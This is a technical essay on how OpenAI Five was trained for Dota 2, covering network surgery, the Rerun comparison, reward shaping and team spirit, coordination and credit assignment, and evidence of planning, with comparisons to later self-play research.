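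Four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, but most of the variants ran only once, so small differences mean little.

Increasing the batch eightfold, from 122,880 timesteps to 983,040, made training about 2.5 times faster. It took eight times as many machines, so reaching the same skill required about 3.2 times as much computation. Berner and colleagues estimate that a two-month run with the larger batch would have taken at least five months with the smaller one. They had hoped for a speedup proportional to the number of machines. The speedup was greater at a TrueSkill of 175 than at 100, so it may have continued to grow, but 175 is still far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. They did not retune the other settings for each batch size, which may have limited the speedup from larger batches.

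At first the rollout machines finished a whole match before sending any data. By then the data could be hours old, and the optimizers had changed the parameters thousands of times. PPO evaluates each action relative to the policy that chose it, and Berner and colleagues found that updates from such old data were often useless or destructive. To measure the effect, they held data back in a queue. A delay of about eight parameter versions slowed training considerably, although it amounts to only a few minutes in a run of many months. In the final system, they therefore aimed for data no more than one version old.

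Some staleness is unavoidable unless the machines wait for each other. Berner and colleagues also tried a synchronous system, in which every sample came from the current version and the optimizers used each sample at most once. It learned about as much per version as the normal asynchronous system, but its machines spent so much time waiting that the asynchronous system reached a TrueSkill of 150 nearly three times as fast.

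An optimizer that works faster than new data arrives will train on the same samples repeatedly. Berner and colleagues tested this by removing rollout machines without changing the optimizers. Using each sample two or three times on average could halve the speed of training. If each sample is used twice, the agent trains on half as many new games per update, so if training also takes twice as long, the agent has learned almost nothing from the second use. With the fewest rollout machines, each sample was used 6.3 times on average, and that run got stuck below a TrueSkill of 75, well under the 105 of OpenAI's scripted bot. Having fewer machines also meant fewer different games at once, which may explain part of the decline in performance.

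Producing about twice as much data as the optimizers could use was slightly better than producing exactly enough. The optimizers draw samples at random, so even at an average of one use per sample, they draw some twice and miss others. In OpenAI Five's own training, average sample reuse was not always ideal, varying between 0.8 and 2.7 as the speeds of the machine pools changed.

### Surgery

Valve kept changing Dota 2 while OpenAI Five trained, and OpenAI kept changing the network, its inputs and its actions. After such changes, developers usually restart training from random parameters. OpenAI instead developed a set of methods it called surgery, which carry the old parameters over into a network of a different shape without losing skill. It used these methods successfully more than twenty times in ten months.

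Adding units to a layer is the simplest case. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1:

$$z = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = 5$$

Now add a third unit. Its incoming weights are random, which gives it an activation of, say, 0.7. Its outgoing weight is zero:

$$z = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 0.7 \end{bmatrix} = 5$$

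The result is the same for every input, so the enlarged network plays exactly as before. The new unit can still become useful, because a small change in its outgoing weight would change $z$ by 0.7 times as much, so training can adjust that weight. If the incoming weights were zero too, the activation would be zero and neither set of weights would ever change. New observations are added in the same way. For example, when OpenAI added timers for the next appearance of neutral creatures, it set the weights on these inputs to zero, and the network learned how to use them during training.

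The LSTM was harder to enlarge because its units feed back into one another. Random weights of normal size would have disturbed the old units, and zeros would have kept all the new units identical during training. OpenAI used small random weights, the largest that did not noticeably lower TrueSkill. On 26 August 2018, three days after the second defeat at The International, OpenAI used this method to double the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

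An exact match isn't possible when the game itself changes. After a Dota 2 update, OpenAI often switched to the new version and let the agent adapt. Where possible, it first introduced a change in a small share of games, as with buyback. After each operation, it set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizers' running averages could adjust before the parameters changed. All the past opponents needed the same operation, since any damage to them would have permanently weakened the pool.

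Surgery could add parts much more easily than it could remove them, so the network accumulated inputs that no longer meant anything. One set of 128 parameters was left over from an abandoned experiment on how heroes share rewards. A team member happened to set them all to zero, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Other random changes to them always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain why setting them to zero helped.

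### Rerun

OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment to find out how well surgery had worked. Training ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019. Berner and colleagues also give 12 June as the end date, but that can't be right, because they say that the run took two months and record a change to its settings on day 42.

Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. OpenAI Five had used about 770 by the time it played OG. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

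The 770 petaflop/s-days equal about five runs like Rerun, so surgery saved computation only if OpenAI would otherwise have started over more than five times. Berner and colleagues calculate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they concede that they would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. The stronger argument for surgery is that it saved time. A new run took two months, far longer than the gap between Valve's updates. One update reached OpenAI Five eight days before the match against OG, which was too little time to train a new run.

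The result also suggests that surgery limits skill, since OpenAI Five levelled off below the point that Rerun reached. But Rerun also had the large LSTM, all the observations and a cleaner schedule of settings from the first day, while OpenAI Five had spent months with a smaller network and many experimental changes. The comparison can't separate the effect of surgery from these advantages. Berner and colleagues also measured Rerun mainly against a closely related program, and they list no match between Rerun and a professional team.

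Rerun also differed from the original training run. Its agents got steadily worse while an item called Divine Rapier was in the game, and they improved again when OpenAI banned it. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and anyone can pick it up, which probably made rewards harder to predict. OpenAI Five had coped with the item, perhaps because it met the Rapier only late in training, so the gradual approach sometimes helped.

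### What the compute figures leave out

The figures of 150 and 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the optimizers' computation, which made up about 30% of the money spent on a run. Choosing the commands took about another 30%, running the games 30%, and everything else 10%.

The figures also exclude failed experiments, small test runs and any training before the last restart. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking the number for OpenAI Five "with a large grain of salt", and they consider the Rerun number more reliable. The Rerun number is a more reliable measure of one run, but it is far too low as an estimate of what it takes to build such an agent, because Rerun depended on settings and code that OpenAI had worked out over the preceding years.

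### Self-play in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use self-play to master games, now often at a small fraction of the cost. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, spent a few thousand dollars training Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Unlike OpenAI Five, Ataraxos searches during play, estimating what the hidden pieces might be and trying out moves before choosing one. To avoid cycling through the same strategies, training makes large changes to the policy only while a strong penalty restrains it, and smaller changes as the penalty weakens. The same methods produced record results in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in dou dizhu, where two players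 team up against a third.

Fast simulators are one reason training took less compute. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent in seven days on four GPUs. Their simulator can compute more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU, a speed nobody can approach with Dota 2.

Other papers apply self-play to language models. *GameSmith* (2026) generates new games for the models to play against themselves, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses self-play after training, without a separate program to check the answers.

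Driving has become another major use of self-play. One policy controls many simulated cars that share the road, with up to 64 road users at once in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). The best-known result comes from Gigaflow, a simulator in which cars covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, though they drove among copies of themselves. A group that hopes to put such a policy on the road in the Estonian city of Tartu reports in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) that its own models have not matched this performance.

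Training from camera images takes much more computation than training from lists of numbers, as OpenAI also found. Rowe and colleagues address this by training in two stages. They first train a small "teacher" policy by self-play on positions and speeds, then train a larger network, which receives only images, to copy the teacher's actions. The larger network controls all the cars during this second stage, so it still learns from its own mistakes. After they adapted it to real camera images, it scored 38.5 in a photorealistic simulator, compared with 38.1 for the best system in the comparison that had learned from human driving.

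Unlike a Dota 2 team, which tries to beat its opponents, a self-driving car has to get along with the people around it. A policy that maximizes reward among its own copies may behave in ways that human drivers don't expect, which *SPACeR* (2025) describes as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Several groups therefore add some human data. In one test in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding half an hour of human driving data cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 29.9% to 18.0% for policies trained on 100 maps. Training on 10,000 maps without human data lowered the rate to 4.1%.

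## Rewarding a team and coordinating five heroes

OpenAI had to decide how to divide the credit for a win among OpenAI Five's five heroes. Suppose three heroes win a fight, a fourth defends a tower, and the fifth walks in circles. If all five receive the same reward for winning, training also makes walking in circles more probable. This error averages out over many games, but it slows learning. If each hero receives only the reward it earns, a hero who dies to save a teammate learns to avoid doing so. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which individual rewards may not match the team's goal, while shared rewards make it hard to tell which agent contributed most.

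### The shaped reward

A win arrives only once, after some 20,000 steps. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which adds rewards for events along the way. Team members drew up the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues report that it needed only minor changes later. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
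| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying the first, second or third tower in a lane | 2.25, 3 or 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
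| Last-hitting a creep | −0.16 | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | That hero |

(Barracks are buildings in the base. Destroying them makes the attackers' creeps stronger.)

The negative rewards for kills and last hits look like mistakes, but both events also bring gold and experience, which would make them worth too much without a deduction. A last hit comes to about 0.4 in total. For buildings, the team earns two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the rest when it falls, so an attack that fails still earns something. Health counts for more when a hero has little of it. A hero at a fraction $x$ of full health has a score of

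$$\frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

which the program multiplies by 2. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56, and losing the other half costs 1.44.

OpenAI added the lane penalty in response to poor teamwork. At one stage the five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came, which worked well in the short term but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. OpenAI set the penalty so that seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced a hero's reward about as much as dying did. The penalty made little difference in a later comparison of early training with and without it, so the heroes might have learned to spread out anyway.

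Two adjustments apply to the whole list. The first subtracts the enemies' average reward from each hero's own, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, neither team gains reward from it. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that this stops the agents from finding situations that benefit both sides. Because of this adjustment, losing a match also lowers each hero's reward by 5.

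The program also shrinks every reward except the one for the result as the match goes on. A reward $\rho$ earned $T$ minutes into the game becomes

$$\rho \times 0.6^{\,T/10}$$

Heroes grow so much stronger during a match that, without this correction, most of the reward would come from the late game and training would neglect the opening. Destroying barracks brings $6 \times 0.216 \approx 1.3$ in the 30th minute and only 0.6 in the 45th, while a win always brings 5. The smaller rewards therefore guide play early in a match but count for less relative to the result as the match goes on.

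With a shaped reward, the policy that earns the most may also not be the one that wins most often. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding only changes in a score for the current situation, so an agent that loses what it gained also loses the reward, and the best policy stays the same. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this method but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold that it later loses.

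There is some evidence that the shaped reward did not always reflect how often the agent won. Setting the 128 leftover parameters to zero made the agent win more often, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not found the improvement. But the reward didn't have to be perfect. The agent beat amateur teams in June 2018 even though its code contained a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

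### Team spirit

OpenAI divided the rewards for individual heroes with a number it called team spirit, written $\tau$. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

At $\tau = 0$ every hero keeps its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive the team average. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With $\tau = 0.3$, that hero gets $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.76$ and each of its four teammates gets $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so the total is still 1.

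High team spirit makes sacrifices worthwhile. Imagine that a hero can die, at a cost of 1, so that a teammate escapes with 300 gold, worth 1.8. Leaving aside what the enemy gains, the team is better off by 0.8, or 0.16 per hero. The hero who dies receives

$$(1-\tau)(-1) + 0.16\,\tau = -1 + 1.16\,\tau$$

which is positive only if $\tau$ is above about 0.86. A hero with a team spirit of 0.5 would refuse, although the team would profit.

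The disadvantage is noise. At $\tau = 1$, a hero receives only a fifth of its own reward, plus a fifth of each teammate's. If the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the teammates' contribution has twice the standard deviation of the hero's own. At $\tau = 0.3$, it has about 16% of the hero's own. A hero who is still learning to hit creeps can therefore learn much more at $\tau = 0.3$.

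OpenAI therefore started team spirit low and raised it during training, from 0.3 to 1 in the run that produced the final agent. To test this, Berner and colleagues trained small agents with different fixed values. At the very start $\tau = 0$ was best, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run at 0.5 was the fastest to reach TrueSkill ratings of 150 and 175. They hypothesize that 1 would be best later because it optimizes "the actual reward signal of interest", but these experiments stopped far too early to test that. Rerun doesn't settle the question either. It reached OpenAI Five's level with a team spirit of 0.8, so 1 was evidently not necessary for that level of skill, but OpenAI ended the run before the planned increase to 1.

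OpenAI also tried drawing team spirit at random from four values for each game and giving the network the chosen value as an input. It hoped the agents would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play, but soon decided the method wasn't helping.

After playing against the system in June 2018, the professional commentator Blitz said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". This selflessness came partly from the reward, because OpenAI was raising team spirit ($\tau$) towards 1 during training. At $\tau = 1$, 100 gold earns the team the same reward whichever hero collects it, so the reward did not determine which heroes should make sacrifices for others. Later versions of OpenAI Five still concentrated gold on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They must have learned this from the gold's later effects.

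### Rewarding only the result

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent whose only reward was for winning or losing. The credit problem is hardest in this case, because the reward is the same whichever hero or moment decided the match. They had to lengthen the horizon from 180 seconds to about an hour, because with the shorter horizon, the result of a 45-minute match would have had less than a millionth of its full weight at the start of play.

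The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155, about 50 points above the scripted bot, which it beat consistently. It needed many more games than an agent with the shaped reward. The researchers watched its matches and judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. This makes sense because actions near the end are more clearly connected to the result.

OpenAI had seen something similar in one-against-one play. An agent rewarded only for the game's result learned about ten times more slowly, stalled for a while, and reached 70 on a separate scale for that format, while the best agent with a shaped reward reached 90.

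Some coordination can therefore emerge without any reward for kills, gold or towers. How far that coordination could develop is unknown, because the five-player experiment was small and its rating of 155 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. Berner and colleagues consider the additional rewards important for successful training.

### The Divine Rapier

Team spirit may also explain why the Divine Rapier, which can change hands when its owner dies, harmed Rerun but not OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues suspect that the less predictable rewards kept Rerun's network from learning a reliable value function. Rerun trained with the Rapier from the beginning, when team spirit was 0.3, while OpenAI Five began training with it on 28 November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1.

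This explanation is plausible when a teammate picks up the Rapier. At $\tau = 1$ the reward is the same whichever of the two heroes profits from the item, while at 0.3 it differs a lot. The explanation is weaker when an enemy picks up the Rapier, because sharing rewards within a team doesn't reduce that loss. OpenAI Five was also far more skilled by the time the Rapier was introduced, and its heroes may have learned to use the item for that reason alone. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have had to introduce the Rapier late in a run with low team spirit.

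### How the five copies coordinated

The five copies of the network shared their parameters and nearly all their observations, but each had its own LSTM memory, which the others could not read.

Sharing parameters let one network learn from every hero's experience. A separate network for each of the 17 heroes would have had one-seventeenth as much data. Much of the skill seems to carry over between heroes. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained one agent on 80 heroes and tested it with only five of them. It learned about 20% more slowly than an agent trained on the usual 17, although those five made up a much smaller share of its training.

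Two copies with the same parameters and the same information can coordinate without exchanging messages. If the network has learned that Sniper attacks from a distance while another hero blocks the enemy's escape, each copy can play its part and rely on the other to do the same. Tencent's researchers, by contrast, built simulated communication between teammates into their model.

OpenAI Five had one direct connection between the copies. Before the observations reach the LSTM, each copy turns them into a long list of numbers. At each position in the first quarter of the list, the network replaces all five copies' values with the highest one, a step called max-pooling. If the five values at some position are 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, every copy continues with 0.9. Each copy keeps its own values for the rest of the list.

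According to Berner and colleagues, this step lets a copy respond to the few inputs that only its teammates receive, mainly the terrain near each hero and that hero's previous action. A copy could therefore in principle learn something about what its teammates had just done, but not what they were about to do, because the pooling happens before the memory and the choice of action. Berner and colleagues never tested the agent without the inputs that differ between heroes, and they think it may not have needed them.

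OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, which describes the system as of 6 June, states that it had no "explicit communication channel" between the heroes' networks. That was correct for the version that beat amateur teams, but not for the one that beat OG. OpenAI's diagram of 6 June shows no connection between the copies, while its diagram of 6 August shows the pooling step, applied to 512 of 2,048 values. OpenAI must have added the step between those dates, a period in which, it reported, the system went through six major revisions.

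Whether pooling counts as communication depends partly on the definition. The copies don't choose to send messages, but a trained layer computes the numbers they share, so training can influence what each copy passes to the others.

### A team or a single controller

OpenAI Five could be seen as a team of five agents or as one controller with five bodies. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, give a formal reason for the second view. If every agent in a cooperative game sees the full state and all share one reward, the problem becomes a single-agent problem in which each decision has several parts. The fog of war hid part of the state from OpenAI Five, but its five copies shared almost everything their team could see, and by the end they also shared one reward. The same reasoning should apply, with the team's view in place of the full state.

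Each copy chose its own command, but a single controller would also have to split up the decision, because five heroes with 8,000 actions each have more than $3 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. The credit problem also arises inside a single agent. Flavin and Sen tested agents that choose several sub-actions at once, such as where to aim and whether to fire. The best PPO variants in their comparison estimated how much each part of the decision mattered and divided the credit accordingly.

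One reason to call OpenAI Five a team is that each copy drew its command at random without knowing what the others had just drawn. Suppose two heroes can each stun a fleeing enemy and one stun is enough. If each casts with a probability of 50%, they waste a spell a quarter of the time and let the enemy escape another quarter of the time. A controller that chose the commands in sequence could avoid both outcomes. In Flavin and Sen's experiments, agents that chose sub-actions in sequence performed best overall but needed more computation.

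Training can remove much of this problem by teaching one hero to always cast and the other to always hold back, but the problem remains while the agents are still exploring. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cooperation often breaks down when agents that share a policy explore, and treats the sharing as one possible cause.

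Each copy also had its own memory, so the five could make different predictions about where an unseen enemy had gone. The system could also control only some of a team's heroes while humans played the rest, as it did in April 2019, although it had never trained for this.

Agents that share one network can cooperate even when each sees different information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same learning method as OpenAI to small battles in StarCraft II, where each unit sees only its own surroundings. One shared network did better than separate networks on all ten maps compared. When five soldiers fought six, the shared network won 89% of battles and separate networks won 44%. On a harder map, the figures were 91% and 13%.

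Results from two other games in the same study suggest that information matters more. In football drills, every agent saw the full state, so a value function with one player's view had the same information as one with a view of the whole game. In Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, giving the value function the missing cards during training made no real difference with two players but raised the average score from 20.75 to 23.04 with five. OpenAI Five was much closer to the football drills than to Hanabi in how much information each player had.

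Sharing parameters doesn't always help. In *CocoRNA* (2026), agents that each designed part of an RNA molecule did slightly worse with one shared policy than with separate ones, perhaps because their subtasks called for different skills. Dota 2 heroes also have different skills, but they have much in common, and with random line-ups, separate networks would each have had little data.

On balance, OpenAI Five was more like a single controller than its name suggests. Its heroes had separate memories and chose their actions separately, but in training they never had to work with a teammate that saw different things, had a different goal or had learned to play another way. Their coordination is therefore good evidence that self-play can teach one policy to control five heroes, but much weaker evidence that the same training would teach independent agents to cooperate.

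## Learning strategy without a strategy layer

Taking a tower can occupy a Dota 2 team for several minutes. The heroes have to leave their lanes, gather, arrive together with a wave of creeps and often win a fight there. OpenAI Five had no output for such a plan. It made about 20,000 decisions in a match. Training adjusted the network by tracing the effects of its memory back through only 16 of those decisions, about two seconds of play. OpenAI Five still learned to trade lanes and group up for towers much as professional teams do.

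The two-second training window limits how the network learns what to remember, but training can still account for much later rewards because the value function estimates them.

### How a distant reward reaches a single command

At every step the network estimates the return it can still expect, $V(s_t)$. One step later it has collected a reward and has a new estimate, and training compares the two:

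$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $\delta_t$ means things went better than expected. Suppose a hero stuns the last defender of a tower. There is no reward for the tower yet, but the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.3 because the tower will now probably fall. With $\gamma = 0.9993$, $\delta_t$ is $0.9993 \times 2.3 - 2.0 \approx 0.3$, and training makes the stun more likely in such situations.

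OpenAI Five used a standard method called generalized advantage estimation, which adds up these differences over the steps that follow an action:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Berner and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a difference 20 steps later (2.7 seconds) has about a third of its full weight, and one 60 steps later (8 seconds) has less than 5%. Each command gets its credit almost entirely from the next few seconds. This works only if the value function already reflects how events in those seconds affect the rest of the match.

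The value function learns this backwards from the tower's fall. Early in training, its estimate rises only when a tower is about to fall. Once it does so reliably, the estimate also starts to rise when heroes arrive at a weakly defended tower with creeps, and the network then learns to assign a higher value to the moments before they arrive. Over many games, the increase can reach back to when the heroes leave their lanes, so no single update has to connect that departure with the tower's fall minutes later.

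Memory is harder to train. If remembering where an enemy disappeared only helps ten seconds later, training cannot trace the benefit back to the step when the network stored that information. Training can still teach the network to keep information that improves an estimate or a command within two seconds. The observations also included some past information, such as an enemy's last visible position, so the network did not have to learn to store everything itself.

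### How long the horizon had to be

At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9993$, the horizon is

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.133}{0.0007} = 190 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 1,430 steps. Berner and colleagues give 180 seconds for the same setting. The difference comes from rounding, since a horizon of exactly 180 seconds requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.99926.

OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training. The table shows how much of its weight a reward keeps when it is one, five or twenty minutes away.

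| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five, at the start | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 180 seconds | Rerun, at the start | 72% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 360 seconds | Rerun, at the end | 85% | 43% | 4% |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five, at the end | 93% | 70% | 24% |

These horizons were unusually long at the time. OpenAI noted in June 2018 that the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second, while the final horizon of 840 seconds corresponds to a half-life of almost ten minutes.

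A long horizon could also harm training. It makes the return depend on many more events, most of them unrelated to any given command, and if training cannot separate the relevant ones from the rest, the extra rewards only add noise. To test this, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training with several different horizons, and measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller towards the end of that range.

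Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. The experiment supports this, but a longer horizon also changes the agent's objective, because winning counts for more relative to near-term gold and kills. Some of the gain may come from this better objective rather than from more accurate credit for each command. Still, the agent could hardly have improved if the distant rewards had been mostly noise.

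Rerun suggests that the longest horizons were unnecessary. It had reached a TrueSkill of 232 by day 20, when OpenAI began to raise its horizon from 180 seconds to 360. It then matched the level at which OpenAI Five beat the world champions, without the planned increase to 840 seconds. Its longest horizon was therefore six minutes, in a game that lasts about 45 minutes.

### What the network's memory contained

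OpenAI also looked for signs of strategy inside the network. In August 2018, it showed an output that predicted where a hero would be six seconds later. For the final system, Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to read the LSTM's output and predict events further ahead. One estimated the probability of winning, which the draft program also used. Another estimated, for each hero and each enemy building, whether the hero would soon help destroy it.

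Training these predictors was awkward because the training system handled the game in 34-second segments, and most segments ended before the answer was known. Berner and colleagues solved this the same way they had for the value function. If a segment contained the answer, they used it as the label. Otherwise, they used the predictor's own estimate at the end of the segment.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give the rule for events such as the fall of a building:

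$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is $1 - 1/900$, a horizon of two minutes. Suppose a hero will help destroy a tower in 60 seconds, and the current segment ends in 34 seconds. At the end of the segment, 26 seconds before the tower is destroyed, a good predictor will give a value of about 0.8. Discounting this over 34 seconds gives a label of about 0.6 for the present moment. The value isn't a probability, because it falls both when an event is unlikely and when it is far away.

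OpenAI blocked the building predictor's training signal from reaching the LSTM, so the predictor could use information from the network but not change it. That information had developed as the network learned to play well. The win predictor did pass a training signal back to the LSTM, but with a very small weight.

In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimated probability of winning dropped about five minutes in, when the human team killed three of its heroes in close succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane, and its estimate rose to 95%. It won 20 minutes later. Berner and colleagues also replayed the game to successive versions of Rerun. Even version 5,000, still a weak player, produced estimates that partly reflected which side each situation favoured. Later versions' estimates closely matched OpenAI Five's,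 although Rerun had learned from entirely separate games.

The building predictions from the same game are more revealing because they concern what the heroes would do. In several cases the network predicted that all five heroes would help destroy a tower, and they did. In a few others it predicted that one or two heroes would not, and the replay shows them busy elsewhere on the map. At one point Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and the predictions for both heroes rose. OG's heroes chased them away and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower on their own. The predictions of zero were still correct, because they were about whether each hero would help destroy the tower, not whether it would survive.

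Raiman and colleagues tested such predictors on 1,000 games of self-play. As training went on, the predictors identified coming attacks earlier. Their accuracy for the team's own targets reached its best by version 10,000, while their accuracy for the enemy's targets kept improving until version 56,000, the end of training. In one example from the games against OG, the predictors indicated an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. When the team was about to complete that attack, the predictors also indicated towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the abstract, Raiman and colleagues write of predicting subgoals "minutes before they are executed", but the results support a range of 30 to 90 seconds.

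### Predicting an attack and planning one

Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning. It is evidence that the network's memory held information about what the team would do next, but a good spectator can often predict an attack too. If four heroes and a wave of creeps are walking towards a tower, an attack in the next minute is likely whether or not anyone has planned it. The predictors were themselves neural networks and could have learned to predict the attack from a description of the current situation alone.

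Raiman and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's memory was one of the few things that could keep the heroes' actions consistent over longer stretches. The state of the game can also provide some of this consistency. Once a team has gathered near a tower, attacking it may be the best next action at every step, so the heroes will seem to be following a plan even if the network chooses each action from the current state alone.

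*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning more strictly. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The researchers studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Linear readouts of the network's memory predicted the routes along which it would later push the boxes, and did so far better than the same readouts applied to the raw picture of the board. The network sometimes began with an obvious route and switched to a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made it wait five steps before acting, the routes in its memory became more accurate.

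In levels with a short and a long path, they then directly altered the activations in the network's memory so that it would represent the long path as its route. The network solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. The equivalent test for pushing boxes worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, again far more often than random changes did.

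OpenAI did not publish a test of this kind for OpenAI Five. The obvious test would be to alter the heroes' memories so that the predictors indicate a different tower, then see whether the heroes go there. Without it, the evidence meets only part of the standard, because it shows that the network represented something about its future actions, but there is little evidence that the network compared alternatives or that these representations guided its commands.

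More recent work makes it plausible that they did. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained only to predict the next small action of agents walking to a series of coloured locations. The networks developed internal representations of the location an agent was heading for. The researchers could make a network complete longer routes than any in its training data by adding small controllers for these locations and switching them on in the right order. These networks learned by imitating purposeful agents, which may encourage such representations more than self-play does, but they show that a network whose only output is the next action can contain subgoals that control its behaviour.

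Planning in this sense may not have been necessary. A network that has learned over millions of games which positions lead to destroyed towers can move towards such positions without simulating the attack first. Training then replaces much of the lookahead that would otherwise be needed during a match.

### The strategy observers saw

Professional players first noticed OpenAI Five's strategy in where its heroes went. In June 2018, it repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to take control of the enemy's, as professional teams of the time preferred to do. The commentator Blitz said he had learned this only after eight years of play, from a professional team. OpenAI Five also left the opening phase sooner than its opponents, ambushing heroes who had advanced too far in their lanes and grouping its own heroes to take towers before the other side could organise a defence.

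OpenAI took this as support for its belief that the system was optimizing over a long horizon, because heroes who group up to take a tower give up gold they could collect immediately. Berner and colleagues describe an early agent that sought large fights instead of building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but it had no way to recover once it fell behind, and its losses lasted more than 45 minutes. The extra couriers available at the time encouraged this style.

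Later versions avoided fights when they were behind and collected gold instead. They also stopped giving so much early gold to supporting heroes. Some differences from human play remained in the final version:

- It moved heroes back and forth across the map much more often. Human teams usually assign each hero to an area and change this only occasionally.
- It attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, where people tend to be cautious.
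- It used up items and slow-recharging spells readily, while people often save them for a better opportunity.

Irpan (2019), a researcher who wrote about the match against OG the next day, noticed that OpenAI Five also had a habit of paying to revive dead heroes unusually early in the game. He thought this might be a good idea that people had overlooked, or just an oddity of a program that "does play weird, even if it does win anyways".

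The frequent movement fits a system without a strategy layer. OpenAI Five made no separate decision to commit a hero to a lane for the next few minutes, so it could reconsider where each hero should be at every step. People also need to agree on such changes and keep track of them, which took OpenAI Five no extra effort. This explanation is a guess. Berner and colleagues warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

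### OpenAI's explanation: scale

When OpenAI presented the system in June 2018, it wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that long time horizons would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. In that method, an agent learns to choose longer routines or subgoals as well as single actions. OpenAI now thought researchers had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring the game. After the victory over OG, it put this more strongly: "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

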